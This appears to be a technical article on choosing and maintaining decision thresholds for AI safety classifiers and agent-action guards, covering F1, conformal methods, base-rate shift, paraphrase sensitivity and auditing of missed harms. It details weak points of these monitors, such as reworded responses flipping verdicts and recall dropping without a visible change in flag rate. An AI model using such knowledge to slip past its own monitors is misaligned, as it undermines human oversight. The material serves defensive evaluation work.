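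The best threshold for a real guard can be much further from 0.5. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-SafeguardBench*, tested guards on 21,640 prompts and responses in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. For ShieldGemma 9B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, F1 peaked at a threshold of about 0.1 and fell as the threshold rose. For calibrated scores, the best threshold is half the best F1, so the best F1 here would be only about 0.2. But flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.67 on much of this benchmark, where half the inputs are harmful, so the scores must be too low for many harmful inputs. Liu and colleagues also found that Llama Guard 3 leaned towards "safe" on WildGuardMix prompts.

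By contrast, Gemma 3 27B, which has no safety fine-tuning, flagged too much at every threshold, and its results hardly changed as the threshold moved. Adjusting the threshold doesn't help a deployer much here, because so few of the scores lie in the middle.

The same problem with 0.5 arises outside safety. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Saha, 2026) tested six "decision models", which companies sell as fast, cheap classifiers that return a probability, on finding errors in 100 logs from an apartment-leasing agent. The models' interfaces use a threshold of 0.5 by default. Saha points out that a model could score every failure 0.40 and every success 0.10, so that a threshold of 0.30 would separate them perfectly but 0.5 would catch no failures. In the test, tuning the threshold helped some models considerably and others only a little.

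Saha also warns against maximising F1 without minimum requirements, and suggests at least 80% precision and 80% recall for an alerting system. Three of the six models could meet both, but this is hard to establish with 100 logs. If 50 of them contained errors, a measured recall of 80% would have a standard error of almost 6 points. Saha recommends cross-validation, which chooses the threshold on four fifths of the data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this until each fifth has been used for testing. This at least prevents a threshold fitted to the test data from inflating the reported F1.

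The best threshold for F1 also depends on the share of harmful inputs. Suppose again that the logits of safe inputs have a mean of 0, those of harmful inputs have a mean of 3, and both have a standard deviation of 1. On a validation set that is half harmful, F1 is highest at a logit of 1.45, where it is 0.93. If 1% of inputs are harmful, the best threshold rises to 2.8 and gives an F1 of 0.63. A deployer who kept the threshold of 1.45 would get an F1 of 0.20, because only 11% of flagged inputs would be harmful. Public benchmarks are often about half harmful, so thresholds tuned on them are usually too low to maximize F1 on live traffic.

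Choosing the threshold that maximises F1 implicitly sets how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If the scores are calibrated and the highest F1 the classifier can reach is 0.8, that threshold is 0.4, which is the right one if a miss is 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The deployer accepts that ratio whatever the harm is, because it follows from the classifier's F1.

### A false-positive budget

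Many deployers start from the number of false alarms they can tolerate and choose the threshold using a sample of safe inputs. As with recall at a fixed false-positive rate, only the order of the scores matters. This method needs no harmful examples, but it does not measure recall.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, use a version of this method with a guarantee. It comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that compare a new case with past cases by rank. For a new input x and n safe inputs with scores s₁ to sₙ, they compute

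$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

and flag x if p(x) is at most the budget α. This p(x) is not the probability that x is harmful. With 2,000 safe inputs and a budget of 1%, the rule flags an input only if at most 19 of the safe inputs score as high. If the new input is also safe and comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the ranking. Its chance of landing in the top 20 is therefore just under 1%.

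They tested this on phishing and spam emails with a budget of 1%, and compared it with a threshold chosen on separate validation data. They fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, for the task, and prompted two older general-purpose models for a probability.

| Model | Distinct scores | Validation threshold: false positives | Recall | Conformal threshold: false positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
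| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The validation threshold for Claude had four times the intended number of false positives. Chance can't explain this, because the validation data contained 1,705 legitimate emails, and a threshold with a true false positive rate of 4% should have flagged about 68 of them when the budget allowed 17. The likely cause is tied scores. If the procedure found the score at the top 1% of legitimate emails and flagged everything at or above it, it would also have flagged a large group with exactly that score. Counting the tied emails before fixing the threshold would probably have removed most of the difference between the two methods.

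Because of ties among GPT-4o's scores, no threshold gave a false positive rate between 0.1% and 1.5%. Keeping the rate within 1% therefore reduced the model's recall by a third. When Bista and colleagues averaged three randomly sampled runs per email, they got 105 distinct scores, and recall rose to 73.2% at a false positive rate of 0.5%.

### Conformal risk control

A deployer who cares more about the harm let through than about false alarms can set the threshold with conformal risk control. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for AI agents that operate a phone. Before each tap or keystroke, a classifier called the Guardian scores the risk of the proposed action, given the user's goal and the screen. CORA executes the action if the score is at or below a threshold τ, and otherwise passes it to a second model, which can abort, tell the agent to reconsider or ask the user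 to confirm.

The threshold comes from n past actions with binary labels ℓ (1 for harmful) and scores s:

$$\hat\tau=\sup\left\{\tau:\ \frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i\le\tau]+1\right)\le\alpha\right\}$$

The sum counts the harmful actions that a threshold of τ would let through. The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the next action is harmful and also gets through. The rule picks the loosest threshold that keeps the total within the limit α.

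Suppose there are 99 past actions and the limit is 5%. The number of harmful actions let through, plus 1, divided by 100, must be at most 0.05, so the threshold may let through at most 4 harmful actions. If the five lowest scores among the harmful actions are 0.12, 0.30, 0.41, 0.66 and 0.71, the threshold goes just below 0.71. With fewer than 19 past actions, no threshold satisfies a 5% limit, because the added 1 puts the result above 0.05 even if no harmful actions are let through.

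The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past actions and the next one is equally likely. Independent random draws from the same source satisfy this, but consecutive steps of one task don't, because one risky screen tends to lead to another. Feng and colleagues therefore keep all the steps of a task in the same part of the data. They also describe a version that gives more weight to past actions from the apps users currently open most, but they don't claim the same guarantee for it.

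This rule also works without calibrated scores. The Guardian's scores are probably far from calibrated, because about half the actions in its training mixture were harmful and its loss gave those actions extra weight. Both choices push scores up, which may be why the calibrated threshold was as high as 0.952. The next table compares that threshold with fixed ones on 1,075 actions, with a 5% limit.

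| Threshold | Actions executed | Harmful and executed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 85.8% | 0.56% |
| 0.9 | 89.0% | 1.86% |
| 0.952 (calibrated) | 89.95% | 2.42% |

All three thresholds stay within the limit, and the calibrated one lets through the most harm. But the deployer has a reason to expect, before using it, that it will stay within the limit, and can let the agent do slightly more on its own.

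The limit applies to the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. Feng and colleagues also describe it as a limit on the share of executed actions that are harmful, which is stricter. This second share is 2.42/89.95 here, or 2.7%. If CORA executed only a tenth of all proposed actions, half of those could be harmful without breaking a 5% limit. If only 3% of proposed actions were harmful, executing everything would satisfy the same limit. A deployer who wants to limit the share of harmful actions that are executed should calibrate on harmful actions alone.

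The guarantee also covers only the actions that the threshold lets through directly. Another test in the paper at 0.952 compared designs for the second model. In that test, 93.3% of actions were executed and 5.67% were both harmful and executed, which exceeds the limit. The second model probably released some of the actions that the threshold stopped. If the two tests used the same data, it released about 3.35% of all actions, and nearly all of those were harmful.

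### How many inputs a test needs

Conformal limits hold on average over the possible sets of past cases, so the rate at a particular threshold can exceed the limit. If a threshold lets through 4 harmful actions out of 99, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 9%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the rate to be below the limit with high probability, such as 95%. With 99 actions and a 5% limit, the threshold can then let through only 1 harmful action instead of 4.

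They use the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the error rate at which a result as good as the observed one would occur only 5% of the time. It is simplest when there are no errors. If a guard's true false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of no false alarm in 300 safe inputs would be

$$0.99^{300}\approx 0.049$$

If a classifier raises no false alarms on 300 safe inputs, we can be about 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 safe inputs without a false alarm. In a larger test, the classifier can raise some false alarms and still meet the limit, as the next table shows for a limit of 1%.

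| Safe inputs tested | Most false alarms allowed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.83% |

With a small test set, the deployer has to choose a stricter threshold than the false-positive budget requires, which lowers recall. Many public benchmarks have only a few hundred safe inputs, so a reported recall "at 1% false positives" may depend on the scores of two or three of them.

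Comparing several candidates requires more test attacks. Jawad and colleagues study guards that give only a verdict, because the service reports no score or the language model's provider hides token probabilities. These guards have no threshold to move, so the deployer can only rewrite the instructions. Jawad and colleagues generate several prompts, keep those whose rate of missed attacks is provably below the limit, and pick the one that allows the most harmless requests. Testing more prompts makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so they divide the permitted 5% chance of error among the prompts. With ten prompts, each must catch 528 attacks without a miss to establish a 1% limit, compared with 299 for a single prompt. The same correction applies to a deployer who tests ten guards and keeps the best.

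Misses are harder to measure than false alarms because harmful inputs are rare. If 0.1% of live traffic is harmful, collecting 300 harmful inputs by random sampling requires labelling about 300,000 inputs.

### Precision on live traffic

Even with a strict limit on the false-positive rate, most flags can be false alarms. Suppose a service handles a million inputs, 0.1% of them harmful, and its guard has 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 800 of the 1,000 harmful inputs and 9,990 of the 999,000 safe ones, so only 7.4% of its flags are correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.08%, and confirming that rate takes at least 3,700 safe inputs.

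When harm is this rare, the deployer doesn't need labels to set a threshold for a target false-positive rate. In the example, the guard flags 1.08% of all traffic, which is nearly the same as its false-positive rate. A threshold that flags 1% of ordinary traffic therefore keeps the false-positive rate close to 1%.

OpenAI (2026) documented this kind of evaluation in November, in a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. The card has separate sections on precision in live traffic and on how the company chose the version it launched. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) say in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the card gives substantial detail on the trade-off between precision and recall. They argue that organisations need such figures to decide where to set thresholds and when to involve human reviewers, and that other developers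 of these classifiers don't publish them.

In an evaluation on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). If both tools find the same number, precision rises by a factor of 1/0.52, or 1.9, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This comparison is practical on live traffic because people have to review only the flagged images and don't need to know how many abusive images both tools missed.

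Two companies that adopted the classifier early reported results that aren't directly comparable. At fal, reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, while at invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Even if both companies used the same definitions and the same threshold, precision would differ because their users upload different images. If 0.1% of images were abusive and recall were 80%, a precision of 72% would require a false-positive rate of only 0.03%.

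A single threshold can also affect groups very differently. Rodriguez and colleagues report that the classifier's main signal detected 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. A deployer who looked only at overall recall would miss this gap. Lowering the threshold for everyone would catch more of the abusive images showing Black children but would also cause more false alarms.

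### Two thresholds with human review

The cost rule extends to systems that send inputs between two thresholds to reviewers. Suppose that wrongly blocking an input costs 1, a miss costs 9, a review costs 0.2, and reviewers are always right. If an input is harmful with probability p, allowing it costs 9p on average and blocking it costs 1 − p. Review has the lowest cost when both exceed 0.2, so when p is between 0.022 and 0.8. As the cost of a review rises, the two thresholds move closer together. When a review costs 0.9, they meet at 0.1, the single threshold from before.

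If reviewers let through 10% of the harmful inputs they see, the lower threshold rises only to 0.025, but the upper one falls from 0.8 to 0.42. It is then better to block an input that is probably harmful than to send it to a reviewer who may approve it.

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) applies two thresholds to the plans of AI agents that use software tools. It first checks each plan against fixed rules, then uses a calibrated score to decide some of the remaining choices. If a plan breaks exactly one critical rule, NEXUS blocks it at a score of 0.75 or more and otherwise asks the user to confirm. If a plan breaks no rule, NEXUS asks the user to confirm at a score of 0.70 or more and otherwise allows it.

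The paper also proposes a cost function for tuning these thresholds. It penalizes allowing an unsafe plan and stopping a safe one, and adds 0.3 for asking the user and 1 for blocking. Under this function, blocking is never the best choice, because asking the user avoids the same penalty and adds less. The function has no penalty for users approving a harmful plan, and such mistakes are the main reason to block anything when the penalty for asking is low.

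Review capacity often determines the lower threshold. Bista and colleagues propose automatic clearance for emails with a p(x) above 0.10, analyst review between 0.01 and 0.10, specialist review between 0.005 and 0.01, and automatic blocking at or below 0.005. In their example, a security team receives 50,000 emails a day, 1% of them phishing, and a 1% false-positive rate sends about 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts. But their proposed review boundary of 0.10 could stop nearly 5,000 legitimate emails a day. A team with less capacity would need a boundary below 0.10 and would miss more phishing.

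Saturation can keep doubtful inputs out of review. SEA-SafeguardBench labels inputs "sensitive" when annotators had no clear majority, as with some criticism of the Thai royal family, which makes them natural cases for human review. Tasawong and colleagues found that most of the scores three models gave these inputs were close to 0 or 1, so a review band in the middle would miss most of them. Reviewing a random sample of allowed inputs can reveal such cases, but it finds harm slowly. In the earlier example with a million inputs, the guard misses 200 harmful ones, so a random sample of 5,000 allowed inputs would contain about one.

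## Whether thresholds hold on new data

A threshold usually meets its target on data like those used to set it, but live traffic can differ. Harm may be rarer, safe inputs may look more harmful, the deployer may rewrite the policy, or a different language model may write the responses. Conformal guarantees don't cover any of these changes, because they hold only if new data come from the same distribution as the calibration data.

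### When only the base rate changes

Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 safe inputs, and a guard scores 90 of the harmful ones and 10 of the safe ones at 0.90. That score is calibrated, because 90 of those 100 inputs are harmful. Now suppose live traffic has 1,000 harmful inputs and 99,000 safe ones. If the distribution of scores within each class is unchanged, 90 harmful and 990 safe inputs score 0.90, so only 8.3% of the inputs with that score are harmful.

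Bayes' rule gives the general correction. If π is the old base rate and π′ the new one, the corrected score s′ satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A score of 0.90 has odds of 9. Correcting for a drop in the base rate from 50% to 1% divides those odds by 99, which gives odds of 0.091, or a probability of 0.083. The original score has to be 0.99 for the corrected score to reach 0.5, and 0.9989 for it to reach 0.9. Because bfloat16 rounds 0.9989 to 1, subtracting ln 99 (about 4.6) from the logit difference is safer than correcting the score.

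*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) illustrates that even an ideal classifier needs this correction when the base rate changes. In its simulation, the correction restored almost perfect calibration, and estimated base rates worked nearly as well as the true ones.

The correction doesn't change the false-positive rate or recall at a fixed threshold, so a threshold set by a false-positive budget can stay the same, but one based on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm has to change. If a miss is nine times as bad, the deployer should flag inputs with a corrected score of at least 0.1, which corresponds to an original score of 0.917.

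Any miscalibration in the original scores remains after they are corrected for a new base rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the error stays the same size in log odds but can grow or shrink as a probability. For example, if a guard gives 0.95 to inputs that are harmful 90% of the time, the correction turns 0.95 into 0.16, almost twice the true probability of 0.083.

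The deployer also has to know the new base rate. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) studies how to estimate it after deployment, and notes that overconfident classifiers need calibrating first. A simple estimate uses the share of traffic that the guard flags:

$$\pi'=\frac{\text{flag rate}-\text{false-positive rate}}{\text{recall}-\text{false-positive rate}}$$

With 80% recall, a 1% false-positive rate and a flag rate of 1.079%, the estimated base rate of harmful inputs is 0.1%. If the false-positive rate were really 1.05%, the base rate would be only 0.04%. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate with a standard error of 0.05 points takes about 40,000 safe inputs, so this estimate is of little use when harm is rare.

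### When the correction is wrong

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) uses "prior shift" for a change in base rate that leaves the mix of inputs within each class the same. Its example is a disease outbreak, in which more people are ill but the illness looks the same. The mix within each class also stays the same if a dataset builder draws equally large random samples of harmful and safe inputs from live traffic.

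This assumption is less plausible when a platform's users start writing about different things. Suppose 70% of annotators would call a certain joke harmful. If users post fewer such jokes, the base rate falls, but 70% of annotators would still call each one harmful. Dividing the odds to adjust for the lower base rate would therefore give the joke too low a score.

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) compares the two assumptions by simulating a classifier on one dataset, then estimating the share of positive items in a second dataset without using its labels. The table shows the results when each assumption is right and when it is wrong.

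| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Estimate if classes look the same | Estimate if scores mean the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance of each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Appearance of each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Meaning of each score | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Meaning of each score | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

The wrong assumption causes an error of 3 to 7 points with a strong classifier and can make the estimate useless with a weak one.

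They then used Perspective to estimate the share of toxic comments about news stories in 2022. Late in the year, Twitter's estimated share was lower than Reddit's under one assumption and higher under the other. They think the meaning of scores is probably the more stable property for toxicity, because readers judge the words in front of them. But that meaning still varied by platform, and a comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be labelled toxic if it came from YouTube than from Reddit or Twitter.

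A deployer should therefore check the scores on the new traffic before applying the odds correction. Labelling a few hundred inputs from across the range of scores would show whether inputs scored 0.9 are still harmful as often as before.

### Safe inputs that look different

Liu and colleagues tested guards at their default settings and found that the guards' false-positive rates varied widely between datasets. Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.4% of the safe prompts in the Aegis dataset and 9.2% of those in OpenAI's moderation dataset. On responses, its false-positive rate ranged from 3.5% on WildGuardMix to 35.3% on HarmBench, which consists of responses to harmful requests.

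Which dataset causes more false alarms can depend on the model. In Hu's tests, Mistral 7B flagged 22% of the safe items from BeaverTails and 65% of those from Aegis, while Qwen2.5 7B flagged 30% and 15%. Each figure comes from about 100 items, but sampling error is too small to explain the reversal. A deployer can't measure how one model's false alarm rate changes between datasets and assume that another model's will change the same way.

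Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Karne then measured false alarms on XSTest's 250 safe prompts, which contain alarming words.

The four guards that Karne did not fine-tune further did well on XSTest. WildGuard flagged none of the prompts, Qwen3Guard 0.4%, Llama Guard 3 1.6%, and gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard that reasons before its verdict, 4.0%. Fine-tuning changed these rates considerably, even though Karne reset every threshold to 1% on WildChat afterwards.

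| False alarms on XSTest | Qwen3Guard | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuned on harmful requests and ordinary chats | 13.7% | 37.3% |
| Fine-tuned with extra safeguards against false alarms | 4.8% | 13.3% |

The extra safeguards included harmless training requests that contained alarming words, and a penalty for changing the guard's verdicts on harmless text. They removed about two thirds of the false alarms, but neither guard returned to its original false-alarm rate.

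Prompts like those in XSTest are rare in ordinary chats, so a guard can flag a large share of them at a threshold that keeps the overall false-positive rate within its limit. If a fifth of a coding assistant's safe traffic resembled XSTest and the rest resembled WildChat, the Llama Guard 3 in the middle row would have an overall false-positive rate of about 8%. Developers who fine-tune a guard should test it on safe prompts that sound alarming as well as on ordinary traffic.

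Thresholds can also fail to carry over between two sets of ordinary chats. The WildChat thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations, which Karne filtered in the same way. Some of those flags may be correct, because the filters can miss harmful prompts. But a deployer with enough reviewers for 1% of traffic would get two to four times as many cases as planned.

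gpt-oss-safeguard's scores were so saturated that the 1% threshold lay within 0.00000001 of 1, and 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed between runs on identical inputs. Karne used the majority verdict of three runs.

### A transfer test with seven models

Weng and colleagues tested whether a threshold chosen to meet a false-positive limit on one benchmark still meets it on another. For each of seven vision-language models, they chose the threshold that caught as many unsafe images as possible in UnsafeBench's training data while flagging at most 5% of the safe ones. They then applied that threshold unchanged to UnsafeBench's test images and to HoliSafe-Bench, where the model judges an image together with a text query. The table gives averages over the seven models.

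| Score | UnsafeBench: false positives | Recall | HoliSafe-Bench: false positives | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with the lowest log loss | 5.4% | 17.2% | 17.4% | 28.9% |
| Prompt with the highest recall at the 5% limit | 5.9% | 30.7% | 16.2% | 35.6% |
| Average of 15 prompts | 6.0% | 29.7% | 17.4% | 40.7% |
| One prompt, calibrated | 5.1% | 28.3% | 19.5% | 44.8% |
| Average of 15 prompts, calibrated | 6.0% | 29.7% | 17.4% | 40.7% |

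The thresholds gave a false-positive rate close to the budget on UnsafeBench but more than three times the budget on HoliSafe-Bench. The difference is probably due to the different images, the added text queries and the changes in prompt wording that the queries required. A change in base rate can't explain it, because the false-positive rate is calculated only on safe inputs, and the two base rates were similar (38% and 43%).

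Calibration with Platt scaling improved the probabilities but did not correct the thresholds. When scores were averaged over 15 prompts, it reduced log loss on HoliSafe-Bench from 0.74 to 0.65, but the false-positive rate stayed at 17.4%. Platt scaling kept the inputs in the same order, and Weng and colleagues found that it changed none of 127,428 decisions.

Averaging prompts didn't reliably keep false-positive rates within the budget either, although the rates varied less between models than with the prompt that had the lowest log loss. On HoliSafe-Bench, they ranged from 2.6% to 27.0% with averaging and from 0.4% to 52.1% with the lowest-loss prompt.

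Thresholds can also become too strict and miss harmful inputs. With one calibrated prompt, Llama 3.2 flagged only 0.6% of safe inputs on HoliSafe-Bench, but its recall fell from 23.3% to 5.4%. Making every threshold stricter as a precaution would lower recall further in such cases.

Much of the problem comes from where the threshold is set. If the threshold were reset to give 5% false positives on HoliSafe-Bench, the average of 15 prompts would catch 21% of unsafe inputs, compared with 27% at the same rate on UnsafeBench. The scores therefore still rank inputs usefully, though somewhat less well. The recall in the table is higher because the original thresholds were too loose for HoliSafe-Bench.

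### Changing the policy or its wording

When a deployer changes the policy, some of the old labels become wrong. If a company starts to count the "Needs Caution" items in *Aegis2.0* as unsafe, some false alarms become correct flags and some correctly allowed items become misses, although no score has changed. A formula can't correct for this, so someone has to relabel a sample under the new policy.

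Rewording a policy without changing its meaning leaves the labels valid but can change the scores of a model that has the policy in its prompt. Hu tested this with four general-purpose models on three benchmarks. The largest effect was on Llama 3.1 8B, whose false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 49%, while it missed only 1% of harmful prompts. The rate changed by 7 points or less in nine of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark, but a deployer can't know in advance which rewording will have a large effect.

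The order of the answers had an even larger effect. The models answered A to flag an item and B to allow it. When Hu swapped the letters, OLMo 2's false-alarm rate on Ethics, a set of everyday moral judgments, rose from 3% to 73%, and its miss rate fell from 80% to 2%.

Adding detail to a policy can shift the flag rate more predictably. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared policies of different lengths on Bluesky posts. With more detailed instructions, vision-language models generally flagged fewer posts, and their flag rates came closer to those of human annotators. A deployer who expands a one-line policy should therefore check for harmful posts that the model newly misses, even if false alarms fall.

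### Responses from a different model

The style of the model that writes a response can also affect how a guard scores it. Liu and colleagues found that calibration error varied between response models, though their samples were small. Pinneri and Louizos tested style more directly by paraphrasing responses. In one example, a guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." an unsafe score of 0.02 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.59. If a chatbot update replaced the first refusal with the second, this guard would start flagging refusals at a threshold of 0.5.

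A small language model wrote the responses and paraphrases, and discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. The table shows how often at least one paraphrase of a response reversed the guard's verdict, grouped by the original unsafe score.

| Guard | Score up to 0.25 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.25% | 83% | 50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 0.06% | 24% | 60% |
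| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.58% | 50% | 39% |

The guards' verdicts almost never changed when responses they considered clearly safe were paraphrased. Verdicts on clearly unsafe responses changed far more often, but these groups may be small, since some of the rates are round values such as 50% and 60%. The rates also depend on the number of paraphrases, because a response counts as changed if even one paraphrase reverses the verdict.

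The proposed remedy, fine-tuning on paraphrases, also improved calibration. It requires a target score for each group of paraphrases. Using the group's average score as the target made verdicts more stable but less accurate, because it pushed the guards towards "safe".

Pinneri and Louizos therefore choose the target according to how the scores are spread. If most paraphrases score high and a few score much lower, the target is the 75th percentile of the unsafe scores. If most score low and a few score much higher, it is the 25th percentile. If the spread is roughly symmetrical, it is the 60th percentile, which is slightly cautious. The loss is the average absolute difference between the paraphrases' scores and the target.

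This reduced reversals for all six trained guards. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the average reversal rate across the three score groups fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy on BeaverTails rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. Accuracy rose for four of the other five guards and was almost unchanged for the fifth. However, the average reversal rate weights the score groups equally, whereas most responses in live traffic probably score low.

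The results were mixed on styles that the training had not included, such as legal language and pirate talk. Among responses that originally looked clearly safe, reversals, which are new false alarms, rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B. Pinneri and Louizos measured reversals only at a threshold of 0.5, so it isn't clear whether their training helps a guard stay within a false-positive budget.

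### Resetting and monitoring the threshold

Resetting the threshold on recent traffic has the best support of these remedies. In the test by Weng and colleagues, average false-positive rates stayed between 5.1% and 6.0% when the new images came from the same benchmark. When harm is rare, resetting the threshold requires no labels, and 10,000 recent inputs are enough to set a 1% flag rate with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points.

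Automatically resetting the threshold to keep the flag rate constant can hide an attack. If harmful inputs rise from 0.1% to 2% of traffic, a guard that always flags 1% of traffic can catch at most half of them. The deployer should keep the old threshold until someone has looked at why the flag rate changed.

The flag rate is a warning sign that is easy to monitor. If it rises from 1% to 3%, either the safe inputs have changed or harm has increased, and reviewing a sample of the new flags will usually show which. However, recall can fall sharply while the flag rate barely changes. In the earlier example of a million inputs, 1,000 of them harmful, the guard flags 1.08% of traffic. If it stopped catching harmful inputs altogether, the rate would fall only to 1.00%, which a deployer could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

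A change in the guard is easier to detect than a change in traffic. The deployer can store a fixed set of inputs and rescore them every week and after every update. If the scores change, the guard, its prompt or its software has changed. This check would have revealed the Perspective update in May 2022, after which Wu and Resnick saw much lower scores for many comments.

### Finding what the guard misses

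Reviewing only flagged inputs measures precision but not recall, because reviewers never see the harmful inputs the guard missed. In the same example, reviewers would find 800 harmful inputs among 10,790 flags whether the guard had missed 200 harmful inputs (80% recall) or 7,200 (10% recall).

An audit therefore has to include inputs below the threshold. A random sample is unbiased but contains very few misses. Wu and Resnick recommend using the scores to choose which items to label, and labeling more items from rare score ranges.

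Suppose reviewers can audit 5,000 inputs, and half of the 200 misses are among the 20,000 allowed inputs with the highest scores. If the deployer takes 2,500 of the audit inputs from this group, reviewers should find about 12 misses. The audit covers an eighth of the group, so each miss counts as eight, giving an estimate of about 100 misses in the group. Without this weighting, the audit would greatly overstate the share of harmful inputs in the allowed traffic.

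The other 2,500 audit inputs should come from the remaining 969,210, which the guard gave the lowest risk scores. Reviewers will probably find no harmful inputs there, but finding none in 2,500 would only show, with 95% confidence, that the group contains fewer than about 1,160. With that many misses plus the estimated 100 near the threshold, the guard's recall could still be as low as 39%.

Auditing near the threshold also works poorly for a saturated guard, which gives many of its misses a score close to 0. User reports or a second guard of a different design can help find these misses. They don't replace the random sample, because users don't report everything and two guards can miss the same inputs.
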